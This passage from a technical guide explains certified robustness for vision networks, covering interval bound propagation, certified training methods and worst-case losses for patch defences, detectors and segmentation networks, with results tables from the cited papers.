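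Depth reduces tightness far more. For L layers, the tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the smallest hidden width. A network with six layers of 500 neurons therefore has bounds more than 5,000 times too wide. Starting with smaller weights doesn't help, because both radii shrink by the same factor. These results compare average radii in linear networks, but Mao and colleagues measured the same trends in untrained convolutional networks with ReLUs.

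Training can remove most of this looseness. The paper proves that training on IBP bounds increases tightness, but only for linear networks and under restrictive assumptions, such as every output being loose by the same factor. The experiments are more persuasive. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm with pixels from 0 to 1, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a clean accuracy of 81.2%, while IBP training gave 0.803 and 63.0%. Tight bounds reduce accuracy because they restrict the weights. For IBP to be exact on a two-layer linear network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix can be chosen freely.

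A deeper network needs more of this restriction to reach usable bounds. In CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers trained with IBP at ε = 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Widening a 7-layer network from half to 16 times the standard width kept raising that share, with diminishing returns.

The gains on test images are small. Doubling the width at ε = 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP training, and from 60.87% to 62.03% with a method that uses IBP only as a mild penalty. At ε = 8/255 with IBP training, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%. A wide network can also overload the verifier, as the wider of the two competition classifiers described earlier did. A moderately deep, fairly wide network is a sensible starting point, but it should not be so wide that timeouts begin to rise.

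Dilation can give a shallow network a large receptive field. Seven 3-by-3 layers at stride 1 have a receptive field 15 pixels wide without dilation, and 255 pixels wide if the dilation starts at 1 and doubles in each layer. When all inputs have the same radius, the spacing between the weights does not affect the interval radius. Dilation doesn't suit a network that must withstand patches, because such a network needs a small receptive field.

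Narrow bottlenecks are another risk, and segmentation networks often have one between downsampling and upsampling. Mao and colleagues analyse a linear network that uses random projections to compress its input to k numbers and reconstruct it. For k = 100 and a much larger input, the true radius grows about 8-fold and the IBP radius about 64-fold. No comparable result exists for a trained segmentation network, but this one is a reason to keep plenty of channels at the coarsest resolution.

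### Certificates against patches

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) introduced the first certified defence against patches, which used interval bounds. It required too much computation for large images, and methods based on small receptive fields soon outperformed it. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, *PatchGuard* reports 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.8% certified accuracy for the interval method, compared with 84.6% and 57.7% for its own method.

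*PatchGuard* uses BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 kernels replace many of the 3-by-3 ones. BagNet-17 has a 17-pixel receptive field and computes a 26-by-26 grid of local class scores, spaced 8 pixels apart. By the formula above, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt a window of at most 6 by 6 scores, about 5% of the grid. The defence sets negative scores to zero. For each class, it then deletes the window with the most evidence and adds up the remaining scores.

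This limits what a patch can achieve. If the attacker's window holds the most evidence for a wrong class, the defence deletes it. If another window holds more, the defence deletes that one, removing at least as much evidence as the attacker added. Either way, the wrong class keeps no more evidence than it had outside the patch. The right class may lose both the patch window and one deleted window. If it still scores highest for every possible patch position, the image is certified.

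Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, later compared several receptive fields on ImageNet against attacks that place one 32-by-32 patch, 2% of the image, anywhere in it. Their method also masks parts of the feature grid and checks that the prediction stays correct under every pair of masks. The local transformers restrict attention to small groups of image regions. PatchCleanser masks the image itself and runs a full transformer on every masked copy.

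| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 67.3% | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 73.0% | 70.8% | 42.2% | 137 |
| BagNet-45 | 45 × 45 | 74.7% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 133 |
| Local transformer, square | 32 × 32 | 72.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158 |
| Local transformer, strip | 224 × 16 | 77.4% | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
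| PatchCleanser | whole image | 83.7% | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 80.1%, so limiting the field to 33 pixels lowers accuracy by 7 points before any defence is added. Among the BagNets, a larger field raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy. The smallest field does not always give the highest certified accuracy, though, because an image cannot be certified if the network misclassifies the clean version. On a 10-class subset of ImageNet, *PatchGuard* certified 86.0% of images with a 33-pixel field, 86.7% with 17 pixels and 82.8% with 9. The strip has higher clean and certified accuracy than the square, perhaps because it crosses more of the scene.

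The survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues describes two defences against patches that hide an object from a detector. DetectorGuard, which builds on *PatchGuard*'s networks with small receptive fields, guarantees only an alarm, and they rate its robustness as low. ObjectSeeker masks the image and recovers the hidden object. It loses only about 1% of performance on clean images, but must run the detector many times. Neither guarantee is as strong as the detection property defined at the start, which also requires an accurate box.

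*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing a different fifth of the columns. One network fills in the hidden columns, and another labels the pixels in each completed copy. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label, an attack can change at most two votes, and the majority label stays the same. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, this method certified 46% of pixels as correct against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, but mIoU on unattacked images fell from 53.1% to 24.9%.

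A weaker version keeps the original labels and only raises an alarm when they might have changed. It certified 64% of pixels against a 1% patch, but raised false alarms on 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues object that the clean mIoU does not count these as errors. Yatsura and colleagues also tried labelling the whole image from one small visible region, which gave an mIoU of 0.4%. This is a weak test of small receptive fields because they did not train the network on such inputs.

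Recent work tends to use masking and still focuses on classification. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified alarms to images that the network misclassifies, and *MRCert* (2026) uses masking to certify images that already carry a patch. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers networks that output several candidate labels, and notes that alarm-based defences often have to use their fall-back, which on a road might mean braking each time. Most of these certificates also assume a single patch of limited size, but a sticker that is 32 pixels wide at 40 metres is 64 pixels wide at 20 metres.

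### What the lost context costs

The ImageNet figures probably understate the loss for detection and segmentation. A classifier adds up evidence from windows across the image, so one window on a dog's face can make up for many on the grass. A segmentation network has to label each pixel from that pixel's own window. A 33-pixel window on the side of a lorry may contain only white paint, which could equally be a wall or the sky. Wet asphalt and wet pavement can look identical unless the kerb is visible, and a partly hidden cyclist may be recognisable only from the visible wheel.

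Box prediction also limits how small the receptive field can be. To measure an object's width, an output needs both edges of the object inside its receptive field. If a bus spans 400 pixels and the field spans 100, the network has to estimate the position of at least one edge from the texture in between, which lowers the IoU even if the class is right.

Lowering the image resolution restores context lost by limiting the receptive field, without adding computation. At half the width and height, a receptive field 11 pixels wide spans 22 of the original pixels, and every layer has a quarter as many neurons. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, the ℓ2 size of any perturbation also falls by at least half. The maximum change to each pixel stays the same, because all four old pixels can shift by the full amount in the same direction.

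*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) measured the effect of resolution using 100 street scenes from Cityscapes, a driving dataset with 19 evaluated classes. The certified figures come from a network trained with random noise and hold with 99.9% confidence. The network can abstain on uncertain pixels.

| Input size | mIoU, ordinary network | Certified mIoU, ℓ2 radius 0.17 | Certified mIoU, ℓ2 radius 0.34 |
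|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 512 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 × 2,048 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

Halving the resolution lowered the ordinary network's mIoU by 5 points, and halving it again lowered it by 16 more. Pixel accuracy fell much less, from 97% to 93% over both steps. The loss is therefore probably mostly in classes that cover few pixels, such as poles, signs and distant pedestrians, which count as much in mIoU as the road does. At the larger radius, half resolution did far better than full resolution. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking the image averages out some of the noise their method adds, and that the full-size network was tested with twice the noise it had trained on.

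Half resolution therefore looks like a reasonable first setting for road scenes, and quarter resolution looks too coarse for any network that must find distant pedestrians. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of resolution from the effects of dilation and pyramid pooling. To learn what those two contribute, an engineer would have to remove each one from the intended network, retrain the network, and compare per-class IoU on driving images.

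## Training on worst-case bounds

A verifier can often compute much tighter bounds for one network than for another with the same layers. Certified training tightens these bounds by including them in the loss. Mao and colleagues found that training on interval bounds produces far tighter bounds than adversarial training does.

### Bounding the loss from above

For an image with true class y, the margin over another class k is m_k = score(y) − score(k), and the network is correct when every margin is positive. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of margins is

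L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k))

Robust training replaces the loss on the clean image with the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

minimise over the weights: the average over images of max L(x′), for x′ in the perturbation set

Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe how adversarial and certified training bound the true worst-case loss from opposite sides:

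L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_cert

L_adv is the loss on an altered image found by an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves back to the nearest point in the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. L_cert is the loss computed from a lower bound on each margin. Cross-entropy rises when a margin falls, so L_cert is always at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

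Training that lowers L_cert therefore lowers an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. If L_cert for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every margin is positive over the whole set and the image is certified. No value of L_adv can certify an image, because the attack may have missed an image in the set with a higher loss.

Adversarial training can also leave the bounds loose on a network that really is robust. Take the earlier two-neuron example, add a weight w, and treat the output as a margin:

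m = 1 − w · [ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)]

Both inputs start at 0.5 and can move by up to 0.1. The lowest true margin is 1 − 0.2w, while the IBP bound is 1 − 0.4w, so the network is robust for any w below 5 but IBP can prove it only for w below 2.5. At w = 4, the gradient with respect to w is 0.09 for the adversarial loss and 0.26 for the IBP loss, so training on the IBP loss pushes w towards the provable range almost three times as hard. In a deep network, the gap between the true margin and its bound compounds from layer to layer, and so does the difference between the two gradients.

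### The IBP procedure

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss:

L_total = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_IBP

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute L_clean.
2. Set the limits x − ε and x + ε for every pixel and pass them through the layers with the IBP formulas.
3. Compute a lower bound on each margin, and from these L_IBP.
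4. Update the weights using the gradient of L_total. The gradient passes through the radius |W| r of every layer, so training shrinks the radii directly.
5. Raise ε slightly and lower κ slightly, until both reach their final values.

The third step should bound each difference between scores as one formula, for the same reason as in the softmax condition earlier. Suppose the last layer computes score(y) = h + 0.5 and score(k) = h, with h between 0 and 1. If the scores are bounded separately, the lowest score(y) is 0.5 and the highest score(k) is 1, so the margin bound is −0.5. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and gives exactly 0.5. The method therefore merges the last linear layer with the subtraction and bounds the result once. Gowal and colleagues found that this gave a small but consistent benefit.

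Training raises ε gradually from 0. At ε = 0, the lower and upper bounds coincide and L_IBP equals L_clean, so training begins as ordinary training and becomes harder as ε grows. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual increase necessary. They also lower κ from 1, usually to 1/2. The final training ε can be larger than the ε the network has to withstand. Their MNIST network with 97.77% certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was trained at ε = 0.2, with ε measured in the ℓ∞ norm on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

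IBP training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven attack steps, and 2 minutes with a linear relaxation by Wong and colleagues.

On a network trained this way, IBP alone can certify almost as many images as an exact solver can. The table shows certified accuracy by both methods, in the same norm and pixel scale. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

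| Dataset and ε | Certified by IBP alone | Certified with an exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is valuable for large outputs because it can bound all of a million pixels with only the computation of two passes through the network. An exact solver can't search through cases for each pixel at that scale.

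The accuracy loss grows with the difficulty of the task. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs, at ε = 1/255. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training and 48.48% after adversarial training. IBP certified 6.13% of images, well above the 0.1% that a constant answer would score, but the network is too inaccurate to use in a vehicle.

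### Starting with bounds of a reasonable size

Standard initialisation suits ordinary signals, not intervals. Shi and colleagues (2021) chose the initial weights so that the radius stays about constant from layer to layer. If each output of a layer sums n products, and the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average weight has size σ√(2/π). The radius therefore grows by a factor of nσ√(2/π), and the ReLU then halves an interval centred on zero. Setting the combined factor to 1 gives

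σ = √(2π) / n

For a 3-by-3 convolution over 64 channels, n is 576 and σ is 0.0044. The standard choice, √(2/n), is 0.059, about 14 times as large.

Weights this small shrink real signals to about √(π/n) of their size at each layer, or 0.07 in this case, because the positive and negative terms in the signals partly cancel. Batch normalisation restores the signals to a useful size, but the bounds have to use the same mean and variance as the clean images, so the radii grow by the same factor. In a network where batch normalisation follows every convolution, the smaller initial weights therefore make almost no difference to the bounds.

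Shi and colleagues add a penalty that controls the radii during the early phase. If r_0 is the average radius at the input and r_l the average at layer l, then over N layers it is

penalty = (1 / τN) · Σ max(0, τ − r_0 / r_l)

With τ = 0.5, a layer incurs the penalty once its average radius exceeds twice that of the input. A second term balances the contributions of active and inactive ReLUs. Both terms fade out as ε approaches its target, so they do not distort the final network. The main benefit is a shorter schedule, because ε can rise faster without destabilising training.

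### Why loose bounds often train better

In experiments, tighter upper bounds L_cert on the true worst-case loss have mostly not been better training targets, although one might expect them to be. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with the linear relaxation by Wong and colleagues, which gives much tighter bounds on ordinary networks, and checked both sets of trained networks with an exact solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, IBP training reached a certified accuracy of 95.52% and the tighter relaxation 92.73%. The comparison slightly favours IBP, since it needs little computation, which allowed a larger network and more tuning. The tighter relaxation did better in one setting, CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and Gowal and colleagues judge it more effective at small ε.

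Later results nevertheless followed the same pattern. Jovanović and colleagues (2022) called it the paradox of certified training and explained it by two properties of the bound other than tightness: whether it changes continuously with the weights, and how sensitive it is to them. A single neuron, y = ReLU(x + b) with x between −1 and 1, illustrates both.

The input of this ReLU lies between b − 1 and b + 1. IBP gives y a lower bound of 0 for any b between −1 and 1. Linear relaxation bounds the ReLU from below with a line. The line that gives the smallest enclosed area is y = 0 if b is negative and y = x + b if b is positive, so the lower bound on y jumps from 0 to −1 as b increases through zero. Gradient descent uses local slopes, and the slope at b = −0.001 does not reflect the resulting jump in the loss.

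Sensitivity concerns the upper bound. IBP gives b + 1, a straight-line function of b. Linear relaxation uses the line

y ≤ (b + 1)/2 · x + (b + 1)/2

whose slope and intercept both depend on b. The limits of the next layer inherit both, and the slopes of its relaxation lines are ratios of those limits, so each weight affects the final bound through ever more complicated routes. Fixing the lower line at y = 0 would remove the jump, but not this tangle.

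CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a compromise. It computes the limits of the hidden layers with IBP and then makes a single backward pass with linear relaxation, from the output to the input. Full linear relaxation would need a backward pass for the neurons of every layer. Training combines the resulting margin bound with the IBP one:

m_bound = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP

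A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. The weight β on the tighter relaxation starts at 1, when the IBP bounds are still too loose to be informative, and typically falls to 0 by the end of training, leaving only the IBP bounds.

Another reason to finish with IBP is a finding by Mao and colleagues, cited by Melis and colleagues, that IBP-based training makes networks easier to bound and methods without IBP do not. A tight relaxation gives fair bounds even on a network that is hard to bound, so it puts less pressure on the weights to change. IBP's stronger pressure is also a weakness, because it restricts the weights more than robustness requires.

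### Mixing bounds with attacks

More recent methods relax that restriction by giving up the strict upper bound. Their training losses fall between L_adv and L_IBP and are often closer to the true worst-case loss than either.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set. It runs an attack, then draws a box of radius τ = λε around the point found, moving the centre inwards if necessary to keep the box inside the set. The loss is the IBP loss for that box. With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.25, the box has a radius of 2/255 and its centre lies at most 6/255 from the original image in any pixel. Every radius in the first layer is a quarter of what IBP on the full set would give, and fewer ReLUs become unstable in later layers. But a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the box fills only 0.25 to the power of 3,072 of the full set's volume, and the method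 depends on the attack having found the right region.

TAPS, by Mao and colleagues, divides the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP carries the full set through the first layers, which gives a box of possible feature values. An attack then searches that box for the features that produce the highest loss after the remaining layers. IBP makes the box too large, but the attack may miss the worst point inside it, so the two errors partly offset each other. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

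MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), simply adds the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

If the attack loss is 1.0, the IBP loss is 40 and α is 0.01, the total is 1.39. The true worst-case loss could be anywhere between 1.0 and 40, so the total is a poor measure of robustness on this image, but training on it still lowers the bounds. The related method CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss. Because cross-entropy is convex, this gives a total no higher than MTL-IBP's for the same α.

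Only some of these losses are themselves certificates:

| Training loss | Where the bounds apply | Upper bound on the worst-case loss? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | whole perturbation set, all layers | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | whole perturbation set, all layers | yes |
| SABR | small box, all layers | no |
| TAPS | whole perturbation set, first layers only | no |
| STAPS | small box, first layers only | no |
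| MTL-IBP and CC-IBP | whole perturbation set, with weight α | no |

The first two entries describe the certified part of the loss. Adding κ · L_clean can bring the total loss below the true worst-case loss, so an engineer has to log the certified part separately.

An unsound training loss doesn't invalidate a later proof, because the verifier works from the finished weights. But the training method does affect how much computation verification takes. Networks trained with SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP usually need linear relaxation and branch and bound for each image, which is acceptable for a classifier or a detector with few candidate boxes. Per-pixel branch and bound is infeasible for high-resolution segmentation, so pure IBP or MTL-IBP with a large α seems the better choice there, even if it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. When the methods are tuned equally, the differences in their performance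 are smaller than the original papers suggest.

### How training fails

When bounds explode, the certified loss reaches the hundreds or thousands, or becomes NaN, early in training, while the clean loss looks normal. Logging the average radius at each layer confirms the cause if the radius grows by a similar factor from one layer to the next. The remedies are to use the smaller initial weights or the radius penalty, start at ε = 0, and clip the gradients. If the loss is stable at first but jumps when ε starts to rise, the schedule raises ε too fast.

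Dead neurons are harder to notice because the loss can keep falling. A ReLU whose upper bound is below zero passes on no radius, which lowers the IBP loss. If this happens on every training image, no gradient reaches the neuron and it never recovers. Some inactivity is useful, because a neuron that stays inactive under every allowed perturbation of an image is stable on that image. The warning sign is a steep rise in the share of a layer's neurons that are inactive on every image, together with falling clean accuracy on the training data. Batch normalisation helps because it centres each channel, so some inputs to the ReLU stay positive unless the learned offset is strongly negative. Slowing the rise of ε, lowering the learning rate or adding the balancing term of Shi and colleagues can also prevent the problem.

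At the extreme, the network gives every image the same output. A constant output has a radius of zero, so its certified and clean losses are equal. With C equally common classes, the best constant output has a loss of log C, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. If a useful ten-class network has a certified loss of 5, gradient descent may shrink the last layer's weights to zero, because that lowers the loss to 2.30. The signs of this collapse are a certified loss stuck near log C and a clean accuracy near chance. Training can resume from a version saved before the collapse, with a higher κ, a lower target ε or a longer schedule.

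This collapse can be hard to notice in segmentation. Suppose road fills 90% of the pixels and everything else, treated as one class, fills 10%. A network that always assigns road a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.33, and its clean and certified pixel accuracy are both 90%. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals the problem, because accuracy on the non-road class is zero.

Methods that mix in attacks can lose certified accuracy when the IBP weight is too low. Melis and colleagues lowered the IBP weight in their method from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. The drop doesn't show up in the training loss or in accuracy under attack, so it's worth running the verifier on a few hundred held-out images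 at intervals during training, and raising α or λ when timeouts begin to increase.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are accurate but hard to certify, so recent work uses them as teachers. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, first trains a teacher on attacks and then trains a student with the same architecture on

L = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP

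where P is a network's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher receives the clean image and the student an attacked version of it. The bounds involve the student alone.

The change from MTL-IBP is in the target of the attack term. Cross-entropy against a fixed label keeps falling as the margin grows, so minimizing it always favors a larger margin. Matching a teacher gives a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to the true class and 5% to another, the student's best margin between them is log(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.89. This plausibly helps certification because larger margins tend to need larger weights, which widen the bounds, although Melis and colleagues offer the smoother target only as a possible explanation.

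The AD-CERT experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network, verified with α,β-CROWN under ℓ∞ perturbations. Accuracy under attack means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy, teacher | Clean accuracy, student | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
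| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student is provably more robust than the teacher, since its certified accuracy exceeds the teacher's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues estimate the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, but they tried to certify only ten images per teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each. Failing on all ten is compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to about 26%.

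The student has to train on attacked images for the teacher's robustness to carry over. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained the student to match the teacher on clean CIFAR-10 images only, its accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. With attacked images, the student reached 73.62%.

AD-CERT's lead over earlier certified training is slight. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, it improves on the best previous result for ReLU networks by 0.37 points on average, while sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point. CC-DIST (De Palma, 2026) also uses a teacher, but matches its internal features instead of its output probabilities. CC-DIST's published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is 64.60%, but Melis and colleagues obtained 59.80% in their own setup, with a different teacher and AD-CERT's settings. That gap is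 ten times AD-CERT's 0.48-point lead over the published figure. CC-DIST also keeps more clean accuracy, 81.55% against AD-CERT's 79.21%. A teacher therefore looks worth trying where clean accuracy is the main concern, but it isn't yet clear which way of using one is better.

### Training against motion blur

A shaking camera blurs the picture, which changes many pixels together in a predictable way. Brückner and Lomuscio, in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, made such changes manageable for verifiers by writing the blur as a linear function of its strength. In the simplest version, B is the operation that blurs an image fully and t runs from 0 to 1:

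x(t) = x + t · (Bx − x)

The perturbation set is then a straight line between the sharp image and the blurred one. Flat areas such as clear sky don't change, and edges change the most.

For certified training, the engineer could give each pixel its own interval and proceed as before, but this would discard the links between pixels. Take a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 and a blur that averages each pixel with its neighbours. At full strength the two middle pixels become 1/3 and 2/3. A filter that adds them gives exactly 1 at every strength, because one rises as the other falls. Separate intervals of [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1] would allow anything from 2/3 to 4/3. Merging the blur with the first convolution avoids this:

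W x(t) + b = Wx + b + t · W(Bx − x)

Only t varies, so the interval is exact for the first layer. Later layers still do not track how their inputs depend on one another, but the engineer can reduce the resulting error by dividing the range of t. If the range is split into ten equal pieces, each piece has a tenth of the original radius at the first layer, and training can use the highest of the ten IBP losses. This loss is still a sound upper bound, but it takes about ten times as much computation. Splitting the range this way is not possible for independent noise on thousands of pixels.

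*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) addresses training for this problem, motivated by camera shake in critical applications. Robust accuracy under blur is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, the length and angles of the blur, and the score of an ordinarily trained network with the same layers.

The YOLOv3-tiny runway detector with average pooling was provably robust to blur on most images without any certified training. Layers that are easy to verify may therefore be enough for blur, and an engineer should test an ordinarily trained network first. Certified training becomes more attractive if that network produces real counterexamples, or if blur is combined with other changes that enlarge the set of inputs to verify.

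Other camera effects need their own bounds, and these must be fast enough to compute at every training step. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* presents such a method for transformations such as rotation. Its verifier was between 60 and 42,600 times faster per image than the previous best, which made it practical to use inside the training loss. The tests included images from Udacity's self-driving dataset. The resulting guarantee covers only the transformations in the training loss. If the car's camera may shake and tilt at the same time, training has to include blur and rotation together, because separate proofs for each do not cover the combination.

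## Writing a worst-case loss for boxes and pixel labels

A certified loss for a classifier needs lower bounds on the margins of a single label, but a loss for a detector or segmentation network needs many more bounds. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), which extends certified training to networks that encode an image as a probability distribution, requires the bound on the worst-case loss to be fast enough to compute for large networks and differentiable so that training can follow its gradient. Both requirements also apply to detection and segmentation.

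### Three worst-case terms for a detector

Attacks on detectors can remove correct boxes, add false ones or change an object's label, according to a taxonomy that *LipSSD* uses. They can also shift a box off its object. A certified loss has to cover all four errors, and it can do so with three kinds of term.

Ordinary detector training matches each object to the anchors that overlap it well and treats all other anchors as background. Let s be an anchor's raw confidence, before the sigmoid, and let bound propagation place it between s_low and s_high. The worst-case confidence loss is

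matched anchor: log(1 + exp(−s_low))

background anchor: log(1 + exp(s_high))

The class loss for a matched anchor is the same as a classifier's, with m_low(k) as the lower bound on the margin over class k:

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_low(k)))

For the box, let t_j be the target for offset j, and let the bounds on that offset be l_j and u_j. Detectors such as SSD usually train on the smooth ℓ1 loss h(d), which is d²/2 for an error d below 1 and d − 1/2 above that. Since h rises with the error, its worst value is at one end of the interval:

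Σ h(max(|l_j − t_j|, |u_j − t_j|)), summed over the four offsets

If the target is 0.1, the network's offset is 0.2, and the bounds are −0.2 and 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.005 and the worst-case loss is 0.125.

The certified loss adds the confidence terms of all anchors to the class and box terms of the matched anchors. SSD treats background as an extra class instead of using a separate confidence score, so its class margins separate objects from background as well as one object class from another.

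The total is a valid upper bound because the maximum of a sum can't exceed the sum of the maxima. It is also pessimistic, since the alteration that hides an object is rarely the one that moves its box furthest. Bounds cover every kind of error in one pass, but adversarial training can miss some. *LipSSD* notes that such training usually depends on a specific attack objective, so a detector trained against vanishing attacks may still be easy to mislead about position.

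### Which anchors belong in the loss

Which anchors matter depends on the property. If the detector outputs only its most confident box, Brückner and colleagues have to check every box whose upper bound on confidence exceeds the largest lower bound among all the boxes. With the loose bounds of early training, that could be all 845 boxes of the competition's YOLOv2. Training could not give all of them a good IoU, because an anchor in a far corner of the image can't produce a box that fits the object.

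Training the background confidences down makes more sense. Once some matched anchor's s_low exceeds every background anchor's s_high, the top box must come from a matched anchor, so the class and box terms only have to cover the matched anchors.

If the property is only that the object doesn't disappear, fewer anchors can violate it under ordinary non-maximum suppression. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) give conditions for the object to stay detected. One box must always have the right class, enough confidence and a sufficient IoU with the object. No badly placed box of the same class may have at least as much confidence and overlap that box enough to suppress it. Anchors far from the object can't suppress the box, so a loss for this property could leave them out. Such a loss wouldn't guard against false boxes, which can make a car brake for no reason.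 Liu and colleagues use the conditions for verification, not training, and their guarantee is probabilistic because they estimate the output ranges by sampling.

When the loss includes all the background anchors, they can overwhelm the rest. Suppose one of the 845 anchors is matched and has a raw confidence of 3, and the other 844 each have −8. Now suppose the bounds allow every confidence to move by 6:

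| | Ordinary loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched anchor | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| All background anchors | 0.28 | 107.1 |
| Pull on a shared bias, background against matched | 6 to 1 | 106 to 1 |

Ordinary training has the same imbalance, but there the easy background anchors contribute almost nothing to the loss once their confidence is low. With loose bounds, they all keep contributing. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to lower the bias that all the confidences share until the detector reports no objects, which is the detection equivalent of the constant classifier.

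Averaging the matched and background terms separately would remove most of the imbalance, since 107.1 divided by 844 is only 0.13. But a single background anchor with a high s_high may barely change the average, and it is enough to make the proof fail. SSD training normally keeps about three background anchors for each matched one, choosing those with the highest loss. Choosing those with the highest s_high instead would focus training on the anchors most likely to block a proof. The loss over the selected anchors is no longer an upper bound on the full loss, but the verifier still checks the finished network.

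### Bounding the IoU

Smooth ℓ1 measures errors in the offsets, but the property concerns the IoU, so an engineer may want to use 1 − IoU_low as the box term, where IoU_low is a lower bound on the IoU. The method used to compute this bound makes a large difference.

Suppose a true box runs from 0 to 20 in both directions, and a detector predicts it exactly on the original image. Over the perturbation set, the bounds place the predicted box's centre between 9 and 11 in each direction, and its width and height between 18 and 22. Subtracting half the width from the centre puts the left side between −2 and 2, and adding it puts the right side between 18 and 22. The bottom and top have the same limits as the left and right, respectively.

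The simplest method applies interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula. If A is the area of the true box, a the area of the predicted box and i the area they share, this gives

IoU_low = i_low / (A + a_high − i_low)

The smallest possible overlap is 16 · 16 = 256, and the largest possible box has an area of 24 · 24 = 576. The lower bound on the IoU is therefore 256 / (400 + 576 − 256) = 0.36, which is too low to prove that the IoU stays above 0.5. No real box could produce this value, because the overlap is from the smallest box and the area is from the largest. The corresponding upper bound is 400 / (400 + 256 − 400) = 1.56, although an IoU can't exceed 1.

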